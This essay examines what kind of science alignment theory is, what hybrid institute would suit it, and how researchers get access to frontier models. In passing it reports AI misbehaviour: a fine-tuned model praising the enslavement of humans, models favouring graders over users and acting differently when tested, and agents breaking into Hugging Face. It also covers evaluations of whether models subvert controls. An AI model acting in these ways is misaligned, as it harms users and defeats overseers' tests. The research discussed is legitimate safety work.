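# Whether alignment theory resembles theoretical physics, complexity science or tool-driven biology, and what kind of institute would suit it

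## What alignment theory is, and what a hybrid institute is

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. Alignment theory is the mathematical and conceptual part of research on that problem. It studies why AI systems come to have the goals and behaviour they have, and how people could predict or guarantee these beforehand. The field is small and young, and people disagree about what kind of science it is. Some compare it to theoretical physics. Others compare it to complexity science, which studies how many interacting parts produce patterns that none of them has alone, or to the kind of biology that advances when somebody builds a better instrument. Each of these sciences has its own kind of research institute, partly inside the university system and partly outside it, so people who compare alignment theory to one of them tend to propose a similar institute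 for it.

### An example of misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which the reply to a coding request contained a security flaw without warning the user. As the team expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. To their surprise, 20% of its answers to questions unrelated to programming were also misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, while others praised Nazi ideology or gave illegal advice.

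The effect did not appear when the team trained the model on secure code in the same format. It also did not appear with the same insecure code when the user in the examples explicitly asked for it, say for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters more than the code itself. Weaker models hardly showed the effect, while in GPT-4.1, a later model than GPT-4o, the rate rose to about 50%. Most of the training sets in this and later experiments are at least partly synthetic, so it is still unclear how often ordinary data would have this effect.

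This behaviour was a failure of alignment rather than a case of misuse, because nobody had asked for it. Developers could detect it once it appeared, but they had no theory with which to predict it. The team ends by calling for a "mature science of alignment" that could be used to predict when and why a change in training will have such results.

### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as text in numerical form, passes through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights and applies a simple nonlinear step. The intermediate numbers produced along the way are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations still depend on the input.

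Training needs four ingredients, which Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list as the architecture (the form of the function), the data, the task and the learning rule. The task takes the shape of a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on the data. The basic learning rule is one line long:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the set of all the weights at step t, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and training a large model takes a great many steps. Fine-tuning, which the insecure-code experiment used, applies the same procedure to new data, starting from an already trained network.

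Simon and colleagues point out that neural networks are an unusual object of science because their equations of motion are known exactly and an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient. The obstacle to a theory is complexity, since a network has billions of coupled quantities and its training data are hard to describe simply. These advantages also depend on access to the model and its training data, which many theorists don't have for the most capable models.

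A low loss also does not determine how a network will behave on new inputs, because two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) conclude from this that tests alone cannot establish that a widely used system is safe. Generalisation is a network's behaviour beyond its training data, and much of alignment theory is an attempt to predict it.

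### Theory and the engineering of present models

Most alignment work is engineering. Companies collect human judgements of a model's answers, train the model towards the ones people prefer, test the result and repeat. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* calls this "iterative alignment" and estimates that more than 500 full-time staff do it. Many of the lines of research that the review classes as theory have an estimated one to ten people each. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and say they are not specialists, so the estimates are reliable only to an order of magnitude, but the gap is larger than that.

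Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI development with industrial chemistry. Chemical engineers control the reactants and conditions, and use reaction kinetics to predict the product. AI engineers control the data, architecture and training procedure, and use scaling laws (empirical formulas that link loss to model size, data size and amount of computation) to predict the loss. The comparison stops there, because nobody knows in advance what else the finished model will do. *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), argues for funding theorists on the same grounds, since a developer who could forecast where a training run was heading could intervene before the harm was done and the money spent.

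Some theorists want a new method. In *Returning to ARC*, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit for alignment theory, guesses that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and presents ARC's work as a backup plan for that case. The director grants that the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, with only "a bit of effort" for fundamentally new methods like ARC's.

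### The main lines of work

Simon and colleagues propose the name "learning mechanics" for a physics-like theory of training. It would describe a network by coarse averages, as the theory of gases describes a gas without following each molecule, and experiments would have to confirm its numerical predictions. One success is a rule for how the learning rate and related settings should change as a network gets wider, which lets engineers tune a small network and carry the settings over to a large one. The mathematics strictly covers only the limit of infinite width, and it does not fully explain why the rule works so well at ordinary sizes.

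Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over more than two decades, has much the same goal and different tools. It links the geometry of the loss to generalisation. In the version that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use, each candidate solution u has a cost of roughly

n·ℓ(u) + λ(u)·log n

where n is the number of training examples, ℓ(u) the average loss and λ(u) the local learning coefficient, a measure of how complex the solution is. The solution with the lower cost wins. Since the first term grows in proportion to n and the second only with its logarithm, a simple but less accurate solution can win while data are scarce, and the accurate one takes over later. Suppose the simple solution is the misaligned one. Then training may favour it for a time even though the data, read correctly, point to the other. The theorem concerns Bayesian inference, which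 weighs all possible settings of the weights at once. Real training follows a single path downhill, and the step from one to the other is a hypothesis with some experimental support.

Computational mechanics comes from complexity science. Researchers use it to find the smallest set of states an observer needs to predict a process. Two histories count as the same state if they lead to the same forecast. For example, to predict a traffic light that changes in a fixed order at fixed times, an observer needs to know only the present colour and how long it has been showing. Alignment researchers, including the group Simplex, look for such states in the activations of language models.

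Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the internal parts and algorithms that produce a trained network's behaviour. Its practitioners look for "features", patterns of activation that stand for something recognisable, and for "circuits" that combine them. Researchers disagree about whether this is theory. Arb Research lists it separately from theory, and Simon and colleagues describe it as still largely qualitative, with no agreed definition of a mechanistic description. *Competing with sampling*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that nearly all interpretability research seeks a partial understanding for human readers, whereas ARC wants a complete one that an algorithm can use. Yet ARC's director calls the most ambitious interpretability work "quite similar" to ARC's agenda, and *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, offers a conjecture from that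 agenda as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

Another worry is mathematical. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, Sumio Watanabe (2024) notes that the weights in networks of this type have no unique role, so inspecting them does not show whether the network learned what its designer intended. This is a reason to doubt interpretations of single weights, but a weaker objection to studying activations or whole computations, which is where interpretability researchers mostly look. It is sensible to count interpretability as alignment theory where it aims at explanations good enough to predict behaviour, and to exclude the use of its tools for everyday monitoring. This choice matters because alignment theory's likeness to biology rests largely on interpretability.

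The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to predict what a network will do from its weights, without running it. The usual method is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that instead carries an approximate probability distribution through the layers of a simple kind of network. For a given error, the time it needs grows in proportion to the network's width n, while the time sampling needs grows in proportion to n². At width 256, it sometimes matched sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also did well on rare outputs, which matter for safety because a model might behave dangerously once in a million cases, and a researcher can learn almost nothing about such an event from a thousand samples. So far the method works only on untrained networks,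 whose weights are random, and ARC expects that extending it to trained networks will be much harder.

Agent foundations is the study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are for any agent, largely independent of how current AI systems work. One of its problems is to work out under what conditions a system that can rewrite itself will keep its original goals. Researchers hope to prove that certain designs cannot be safe, and eventually to develop designs that are. The outputs that Arb Research lists include "Agent foundations: not really math, not really science", an essay by Alex Altair, who works in the area.

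### What a hybrid institute is

A hybrid institute is a research body with its own funding and governance whose researchers or students also belong to universities. The examples in this debate are the Perimeter Institute and the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in physics, the Santa Fe Institute in complexity science, and the Broad Institute and the Arc Institute in biology, though some fit the definition better than others.

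Such an institute relies on universities for things it could build only slowly or not at all. Few institutes can award doctorates, so their students enrol at a partner university and do their research at the institute. A joint post can give a researcher tenure, a permanent appointment that protects people who work on slow or unfashionable questions, without the institute having to guarantee a salary for thirty years. The university's name is also a credential, which matters to a student about to spend five years on a field that may not exist in ten. The affiliation also brings library access and journal subscriptions. The institute still decides whom to hire, what to work on and how to spend the money.

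A department can offer students and tenure but little freedom of this second kind. Its members tend to hire people who can teach the standard courses and whose papers they know how to judge. Someone who combines algebraic geometry with experiments on language models is an awkward candidate for a mathematics department, and perhaps for a computer science department too. Most research money comes as grants to individual professors for a few years at a time, so it is hard to keep a group on one programme or retain a team of engineers.

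A stand-alone nonprofit is free to change its research direction. ARC reoriented its research around beating random sampling without needing a university committee's approval, and it credits the change with its recent result. But such a nonprofit grants no degrees, can seldom offer permanent posts, and often depends on a few donors. Arb Research names three funders for the line of work that includes Timaeus, a nonprofit devoted to singular learning theory. These are tendencies, and exceptions are easy to find. Some university departments take risks in hiring, and a nonprofit with an endowment doesn't have to follow its donors' changing preferences.

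Some researchers already combine the two arrangements. One author of the learning mechanics paper belongs to both New York University and the Flatiron Institute, a privately funded research institute, and one author of *You Are What You Eat* belongs to both Timaeus and University College London. A hybrid institute makes such dual affiliations a standing rule instead of leaving individuals to arrange them.

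### The argument from resemblance

People usually put forward the case for copying another science's institute in fragments, a likeness in one place and an admired institute in another. The fragments fit together into this argument, which is a reconstruction:

1. Alignment theory has certain features, such as the equipment it needs, the time it takes to find out that an idea is wrong, and the degree to which its members agree on what good work is.
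2. A known science shares those features.
3. That science's institutes work well, and they do so because their rules suit those features.
4. So an institute with the same rules would work well for alignment theory.

An institute template is the set of rules for whom the institute appoints and for how long, who funds it, what equipment people share and what ties it has to universities.

Premise 1 depends on evidence about alignment theory itself, including how much theorists rely on frontier models (the most capable models of their time, usually held by the companies that trained them), how quickly their ideas are tested, and whether they share concepts and standards. Premise 2 requires comparing alignment theory with physics, complexity science and biology in turn, and the answer may differ between lines of work. Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning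 and describe mechanistic interpretability as aiming to be its biology. If they are right, each resemblance holds for part of the field but is doubtful for the whole.

The evidence for premise 3 is the record of the institutes, together with what is known about how a field's way of working shapes its organisations. A good record alone does not show that an institute did well because of its rules, since one with ample money and gifted people might have done well under others. The conclusion can also fail even if all three premises hold, because alignment theory may differ from the older science in some way that matters more. One possible difference is that alignment researchers may need a company's permission to study its models, whereas physicists need no such permission to study a hydrogen atom. Another is urgency. If existing alignment methods break down, *Returning to ARC* puts the time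 left to find another approach at months or years, which is short for a new institute that still has to hire its professors.

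## How the way a field works shapes the institutes it needs

The argument from resemblance rests on the assumption that a field's way of working calls for a particular kind of organisation. If this is false, knowing whether alignment theory is more like physics or biology would not help a founder decide what to build. Sociologists and economists of science have studied this question since at least the 1980s. They can describe in some detail how fields differ, but they have much less evidence that fitting an organisation to its field improves the research.

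### Whitley on dependence and uncertainty

The sociologist Richard Whitley set out the best-known theory in his 1984 book, *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences*. He argues that scientists work for reputation, publishing to convince their colleagues, whose opinion largely decides who gets jobs and funding. Fields differ in how much researchers need one another (mutual dependence) and in how unpredictable the work and its reception are (task uncertainty). Whitley splits each of these properties in two, making four.

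Functional dependence is how much researchers must use their colleagues' results, methods and materials to do competent work. A physicist at a particle collider analyses data from a detector that hundreds of other people built and calibrated. A geneticist who compares a patient's DNA with a reference genome also relies on other people's work, but she can make the comparison in her own laboratory.

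Strategic dependence is the extent to which researchers must persuade colleagues that their problem is important. It is high for collider physicists, because a collider can support only a few experiments and a committee chooses them. It is lower for a biologist with her own bench and grant, who can spend years on a protein that few others care about as long as one funding panel agrees.

Technical task uncertainty is uncertainty about how reliably a field's methods work and whether colleagues will interpret the results in the same way. Two competent physics laboratories that measure the same spectral line of hydrogen will get the same number, but two cell biology laboratories that follow the same protocol may get different results because they used different batches of an antibody.

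Strategic task uncertainty is uncertainty about what a field should aim for. Before physicists at CERN found the Higgs boson in 2012, few particle physicists doubted that the search was worthwhile. Alzheimer's researchers, by contrast, have long disagreed about whether to concentrate on the amyloid protein, inflammation or something else.

Whitley expects a field's organisation to depend on how much its researchers rely on one another and how uncertain their work is. A small elite can control the equipment and set priorities for everyone when reliance is high and uncertainty is low, as in physics after 1945. When reliance is low and uncertainty high, as in much of management research, he expects loose local schools that seldom need to agree. Biomedical research falls between the two. Its techniques are fairly standard, but no single group can set its goals because it has several funders and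 audiences.

Whitley's theory gives a founder useful vocabulary, but it supports the assumption less firmly than it seems to, because funding and organisation also shape how a field works. A government that puts all of a field's money into one programme makes researchers more dependent on each other's approval, whatever they study. Physicists may work in large, centrally run laboratories partly because physics needs them and partly because states chose to fund physics that way. A good fit between a field and its organisation therefore does not show which shaped the other.

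A science's intellectual order can also differ from its social order. *Social organization of knowledge* (Hjørland, 2007) takes up this distinction from Whitley and gives the example of chemists, who all use the periodic table but tend to group themselves as organic or inorganic chemists, or by area of application. Around 2002 the University of Copenhagen moved psychology from the humanities to the social sciences, which changed where psychologists belonged in the university without necessarily changing what they thought about the mind.

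### Bonaccorsi on search regimes

Whitley's four properties are hard to measure. The economist Andrea Bonaccorsi tried to describe fields in a more measurable way with the idea of a "search regime", which summarizes how research in a field develops over time. *Search Regimes and the Industrial Dynamics of Science* (Bonaccorsi, 2008) describes a regime by how fast the field grows, whether its lines of research converge or multiply, and its "complementarity", meaning what researchers need besides their own intellect.

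In a convergent regime, researchers start from a shared theory, use each result as a premise for the next, and arrive at one general conclusion. In a divergent regime, each result suggests several new hypotheses, some of which contradict each other even though each fits the general theory. Bonaccorsi thinks that sciences that grew large after the Second World War, such as molecular biology, materials science and computer science, tend to diverge.

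Bonaccorsi's explanation is that these sciences apply an old method, explaining a thing by its parts, to more complicated objects. Molecular biologists adopted the method from physicists, hoping to trace diseases to genes. Genes alone turned out not to be enough, because whether a cell uses a gene depends on where the gene sits in the genome, on its relations to other genes and on events in the life of the organism. Biologists therefore share a theory of DNA but hold many competing theories of what happens at the levels above it. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, associated this much diversity with periods when a field has no settled framework, but Bonaccorsi argues that it can persist and grow within a settled framework.

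To test the idea, he collected the 1990 to 2001 publications of about 1,000 leading scientists in high energy physics, his example of an established science, and the same number in computer science, his example of a new one. He treated words in titles and keywords as rough signs of research topics, and authors' affiliations as signs of which organisations the research needed.

| Bonaccorsi's measure | High energy physics | Computer science |
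|---|---|---|
| Publications in the sample | 41,770 | 9,062 |
| Words in a given year that had not appeared before | 20–25% in most years | 40–60% |
| Concentration of use among the 250 commonest words (Herfindahl index) | 43.4 | 8.3 |
| Correlation between word rankings in 1991–1995 and 1996–2000 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Papers with at least one author from a company | 13.1% | 21.3% |
| Papers with both company and university authors | 7.5% | 17.8% |

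The Herfindahl index adds up the squares of the words' shares, so it is high when a few words dominate. All three word measures indicate that physicists went on using the same core vocabulary through the decade, while computer scientists kept replacing theirs.

The affiliations differ too. Of the physics papers, 40.7% had at least one author from a government laboratory or another research centre outside the universities, and no company is among the 100 most common affiliations. In the equivalent list for computer science, companies account for 10.5% of all mentions, with IBM near the top.

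Bonaccorsi reports that almost 100,000 scientists took up nanotechnology in less than ten years, and that new words entered the field at an increasing rate. Of the 4,828 nanotechnology patents he examined, 3,221 had at least one inventor who had published scientific papers in the field. Patents from mixed teams of publishing scientists and other inventors scored best on an index of patent quality, which he takes as a sign that the field gains from close contact between laboratories and industry.

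His discussion of three kinds of complementarity is more useful for designing institutes than the word counts. Technical complementarity is the need for equipment. The older big sciences needed a few enormous machines, and governments created separate international bodies to run them. Nanotechnology and biotechnology need medium-sized, general-purpose facilities, such as atomic force microscopes and databases of gene sequences, which a region or country can easily afford but a department cannot. Cognitive complementarity is the need to combine different kinds of expertise, and joint laboratories and new doctoral programmes are among the ways to meet it. Institutional complementarity is the need for contributions from several kinds of organisation. In biomedical research, hospitals have the data on patients, while university departments and molecular biology laboratories have the data on genes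 and proteins, and the data are not shared unless somebody coordinates these organisations.

Bonaccorsi calls his results preliminary and his indicators crude, and asks for validation on a much larger scale. One reason to share his caution is that the physics sample is more than four times as large as the other, which makes its word rankings less noisy and would alone raise the correlation between one period and the next. The two groups of scientists also may not be comparable. He describes both as the most cited in their fields, but according to his appendix, the physicists came from a list of the most productive. He also concedes that a burst of funding can make a field grow suddenly, though he doubts that funding could explain all the differences he found.

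Physics is also more varied than his comparison suggests. He quotes the theoretical physicist John Barrow, who says that a particle physicist will describe the world as simple, while a condensed matter physicist, who studies solids and liquids, will describe it as complicated and haphazard, much as a biologist would. Anyone who thinks alignment theory resembles physics therefore still has to specify which branch of physics they mean.

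### A check on three fast-growing fields

If Bonaccorsi's categories are good enough to guide the design of an institute, fields in the same category should have roughly similar needs. Heimeriks and Leydesdorff (2011), in *Emerging Search Regimes*, studied biotechnology, genomics and nanotechnology, which all count as fast-growing and divergent. They gathered the articles published in each field's core journals between 1998 and 2008, which came to 8,617 in biotechnology, 21,833 in genomics and 84,044 in nanotechnology.

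The yearly number of papers rose by 56% in genomics, 60% in biotechnology and 131% in nanotechnology, and the average number of authors per paper rose in all three fields. The fields were less alike in other respects.

Genomics had the most widely shared topics at the start, when more than 30% of papers had the words "gene" and "human" in their titles. It was also the most collaborative field. By 2008 the average paper had about six authors, and 74% of papers had authors in more than one country. Heimeriks and Leydesdorff take this as a sign of high mutual dependence in Whitley's sense. That is plausible for a field built on shared genome data, although author lists can also grow because customs about credit change.

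In biotechnology, a paper's topic was more closely tied to the country it came from than in the other two fields, perhaps because of links with local industries. Biotechnology titles also increasingly shared a few words, such as "cell" and "protein". This does not fit the label "divergent" well, even though the variety of topics rose across the period. Nanotechnology had the widest spread of topics, and they were only loosely tied to place, so a newcomer almost anywhere could find something to add.

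An institute's location might therefore matter a good deal in biotechnology and much less in nanotechnology, while a genomics institute would need strong international partners. Bonaccorsi's category isn't enough to determine these needs. Heimeriks and Leydesdorff also criticize his framework for not explaining what makes something a regime or how a field moves from one to another, and they say that earlier theories, including Whitley's, have little empirical support.

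Heimeriks and Leydesdorff found one sign that money can reshape a field. In 1998, universities, companies and public laboratories tended to work on different topics in nanotechnology. By 2008 this division of labour had largely gone. The change coincided with a surge of government funding between 2000 and 2003, which they suggest contributed to it. The timing is weak evidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring what a field needs from how it is organised now, since a different funder might have produced a different field.

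They advise governments not to copy research policies from one country or field to another. This bears directly on institute templates, but they infer the danger from the differences between fields and did not follow any copied policy to see whether it failed.

### Evidence that organisation changes research

A stronger test would compare similar scientists who work under different rules. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) does this for two ways of funding the life sciences in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, is itself close to a hybrid institute, because it employs scientists who keep their laboratories at universities. It appoints them for five years at a time, judges the person rather than a planned project, and is lenient at the first review. A scientist whose appointment it does not renew gets a further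 period of support to wind down. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, typically gives grants of three to five years for stated aims, and a scientist who has not delivered may struggle to renew one.

The economists followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s and compared them with 393 life scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on ordinary grants. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records were most like those of the HHMI scientists (propensity-score weighting). Then they compared how much each group's output changed after the date of appointment, so that a constant difference in ability between the groups would cancel out.

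By their preferred estimates, the HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. Failures also rose, with HHMI scientists publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than any they had published before their appointment. They also moved further from the subjects of their earlier research. These results are what one would expect if secure scientists take more risks. Azoulay told MIT News, "The researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

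HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, however, and weighting can correct only for differences that appear in the records. If the selection panel could tell from conversations or unpublished results who was about to do their best work, those scientists would have pulled ahead under any funder. The extra failures are some evidence against this explanation, because a panel that was simply good at picking winners should not have picked scientists who had more failures. But selection could still explain the failures if the panel also preferred people who were already inclined to take risks.

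It is also unclear which part of the HHMI arrangement produced the results, because the scientists received long appointments, freedom, generous money and a famous name together. A founder who copied only the five-year term might get much less benefit than the estimates suggest. The prestige of the appointment could even have raised the citation counts by drawing more readers to the papers.

Even so, this is much better evidence than the fact that an admired institute has certain rules. It makes it likely that organisation affects what scientists do, and it gives some support to long appointments, which the Arc Institute also offers. But it does not test whether rules must match the field. That would require trying the same rule in two fields and seeing whether it helps more in one. Patience and money may help good scientists in every field. If so, an institute for alignment theory should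 offer both, and the choice between physics and biology as a model would matter less than people assume.

### Three questions for a founder

Nobody has shown that any science needs its own kind of institute, so it is safer to consider which features of a field plausibly affect specific institute rules. A founder can identify these features in any field by asking three questions, which draw on Whitley and Bonaccorsi but are simpler than either of their theories.

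An institute's design should depend on which input is scarce, meaning the one whose lack most often stops competent researchers from doing the work. If it is a machine, the institute should buy one and decide who may use it. If it is data that hospitals hold, agreements with hospitals matter more than a building. In some kinds of mathematics, researchers lack time and the company of the few people who understand the problem, so the money should go into posts and visits. Researchers can usually say what held up their last project, and their answers are a better guide to what is scarce than the name of their discipline.

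**How do researchers check a result?** Both the time a check takes and the clarity of its answer matter. A biochemist may know within days whether an enzyme works. A mathematician may wait months for colleagues to read a long proof, but they normally agree about it in the end. A physicist with a theory of very high energies may wait decades for a machine that could test it. A review after three years can tell good work from bad where checks are quick and clear. If checks are slow, reviewers have to judge by something else, probably reputation or the number of papers, and short appointments then push people towards work that looks productive. The HHMI results come from a science where many experiments give an answer within a few years, so longer appointments may be worth having even where checking is not especially slow.

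If researchers largely agree on which problems matter, a director can set one programme, hire for it and buy specialised equipment. If they disagree, a single programme commits the institute to one school of thought, and it may be wiser to support several groups, keep the equipment general and invite visitors who think those groups are wrong. People can agree on problems but not on methods, or the reverse, which is why Whitley separated strategic uncertainty (about problems) from technical uncertainty (about methods). A founder could get a rough measure of agreement on problems in a week by asking twenty researchers, separately, to name the five they would most like to see solved, then counting how many problems appear on more than a few lists.

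## How much alignment theory depends on access to frontier models

Access to frontier models is the input most likely to be scarce for alignment theorists who work outside the AI companies. A theorist can study such a model, as a biologist studies a mouse, or use it as a tool to prove lemmas, write code and run experiments on something else. A chat window is enough for help with a proof, but to find out how a model came to have a goal, she may need its training records, which companies rarely release for their best models.

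### Levels of access

| What the researcher gets | What she can do with it | Research that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window or API (a connection for sending text to a model from a program) | Ask questions and record the answers | Tests of behaviour |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Train the model further on her own data, without seeing its weights | Experiments like the insecure-code one |
| Activations | Read and change the intermediate numbers while the model runs | Most mechanistic interpretability; the search for predictive states in computational mechanics |
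| Weights | Run the model on her own machines, compute gradients, alter any part | Predicting behaviour from weights, as ARC hopes to; measuring the local learning coefficient |
| Checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Compare the model at different stages | Singular learning theory's account of how one solution replaces another |
| The training run | See the data, code and settings, and repeat the run with one thing changed | Learning mechanics; tests of what gives a model its goals |

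Agent foundations has no row because researchers can work on it without any model. The rows do not form a strict order of access. For example, a researcher who fine-tunes a model through an API cannot see its activations, and a company can let outsiders query a checkpoint without sharing its weights.

Most alignment theory needs deep access to a model more than it needs a large model. To test a theory of training, researchers in learning mechanics have to change one setting and train again, perhaps hundreds of times. Nobody can afford to do that with a frontier model, including the company that owns it, so these researchers train small networks instead. ARC's recent result concerns untrained networks that would fit on a laptop. For this kind of work, a modest cluster of computers provides every level of access in the table.

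Studying a model's goals is different, because small networks do little that anyone would call pursuing a goal. Much of the relevant behaviour seems to come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that a grader scores highly. Apollo Research tests whether models work covertly against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists findings from its earlier work with OpenAI, including that models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning goes on, and that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. To observe a trend like the first, a researcher needs checkpoints from a long training run of a model capable enough to reason about its grader, and at present that usually means a company's model.

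### What outsiders can get

Independent researchers used to have much less to work with. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* (Greenspan, January 2025) reported that independents and small organisations were largely limited to models about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose largest version had 1.5 billion weights. It said the large companies were experimenting on the newest systems behind "a mounting wall of secrecy". Much larger open-weight models already existed, so independents were limited by money and computing power as well as by permission.

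Open-weight models have since improved enough that anyone who can afford to run them can work with models close to the frontier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Comparisons between individual models are less certain. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in April 2026, scored 151.6, and GPT-5.5, released the same week, scored 158.2, but the uncertainty ranges around the two scores overlap.

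The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's summary page, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. An independent analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because people who run them often reach open models through outside hosting services to keep their questions secret, and faults in those services can lower the scores. Four to eight months is a reasonable range for now.

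These figures compare what models can do but leave out how they were trained, which matters to a theorist because two models with the same score may have had very different training. Most open-weight releases include only the finished weights, but a few developers also publish training data or checkpoints. The nonprofit EleutherAI, for example, released 154 checkpoints for each of its Pythia models in 2023, and the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and code for its OLMo models. These fully open models have been much smaller than the strongest open-weight ones, so outsiders seldom have the complete training history of a nearly current model.

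Few university groups have computers large enough to run the biggest models, even when they have the weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, funded by the US National Science Foundation and led by a team at Northeastern University, was set up to address this. It keeps large open-weight models running on shared machines. A researcher submits a short program that specifies which activations to record or change, and gets back the results. This is the kind of medium-sized shared facility that Bonaccorsi describes in biotechnology. It can host only models whose developers have released the weights, so it does not give researchers access to closed models.

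The companies also run programmes for outside researchers, which have mostly offered free or cheap use of the API. Greenspan mentions researcher access programmes, fellowships and red-teaming networks (groups who try to make a model misbehave to find its flaws). She worries that these reward outsiders for working within the companies' existing frameworks and discourage riskier formulations of the problem. This is plausible, although she gives no example of a researcher who changed direction for this reason. A more basic limit is that API credits provide only the access described in the top row of the table, or sometimes the top two rows.

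### Embedded evaluators

In the autumn of 2026, outsiders obtained much deeper access, but for safety evaluation. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access. He did so after details emerged of an attack in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

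Anthropic first chose Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. In October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI's first four assessors, named on 16 November in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and the interpretability company Goodfire.

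The OpenAI assessors can see a good deal that outsiders normally cannot. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, setting its own priorities within that run. It may query checkpoints and read records of what the model did during training. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected unreleased models, checkpoints and training data. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers.

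Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' scopes are narrow, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

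These arrangements mainly serve auditors. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the purpose as assessing how the company operates, checking that it keeps its safety commitments and finding its blind spots. Transluce is reviewing whether OpenAI's tests catch deception. An auditor starts with a claim and looks for evidence against it, which a team can do in six weeks. A theorist often doesn't know at the start which measurement will matter, and may want to return to the same checkpoint a year later with a better idea.

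Goodfire is the partial exception, since its interpretability researchers will study the insides of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will publish some findings, but that its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

Even so, some of the auditors' questions are close to theory. Apollo Research will ask whether training gave a model an incentive to subvert its developers' controls, and a theorist studying how goals form would want the same data. The pilots show that a company can open its training records to outsiders when it has a strong enough reason. Theorists have yet to give companies such a reason, and the prospect that they might understand something in five years will be less persuasive than the case auditors could make after a public disaster.

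### What an outsider may publish afterwards

Access is much less useful to scientists who cannot show colleagues their evidence. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish anything about the internal-only models. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and both Transluce and Apollo can say publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

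METR recently used about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff at Anthropic to estimate that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year before. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that redactions limited how detailed METR's estimates could be. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and, he says, could help others to speed up.

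His second reason is serious, especially for theory, because a good account of why a training method works also helps people train better models. A company might tolerate an auditor's report that its model cheats on tests but object to a paper explaining which feature of the training data made the model so capable.

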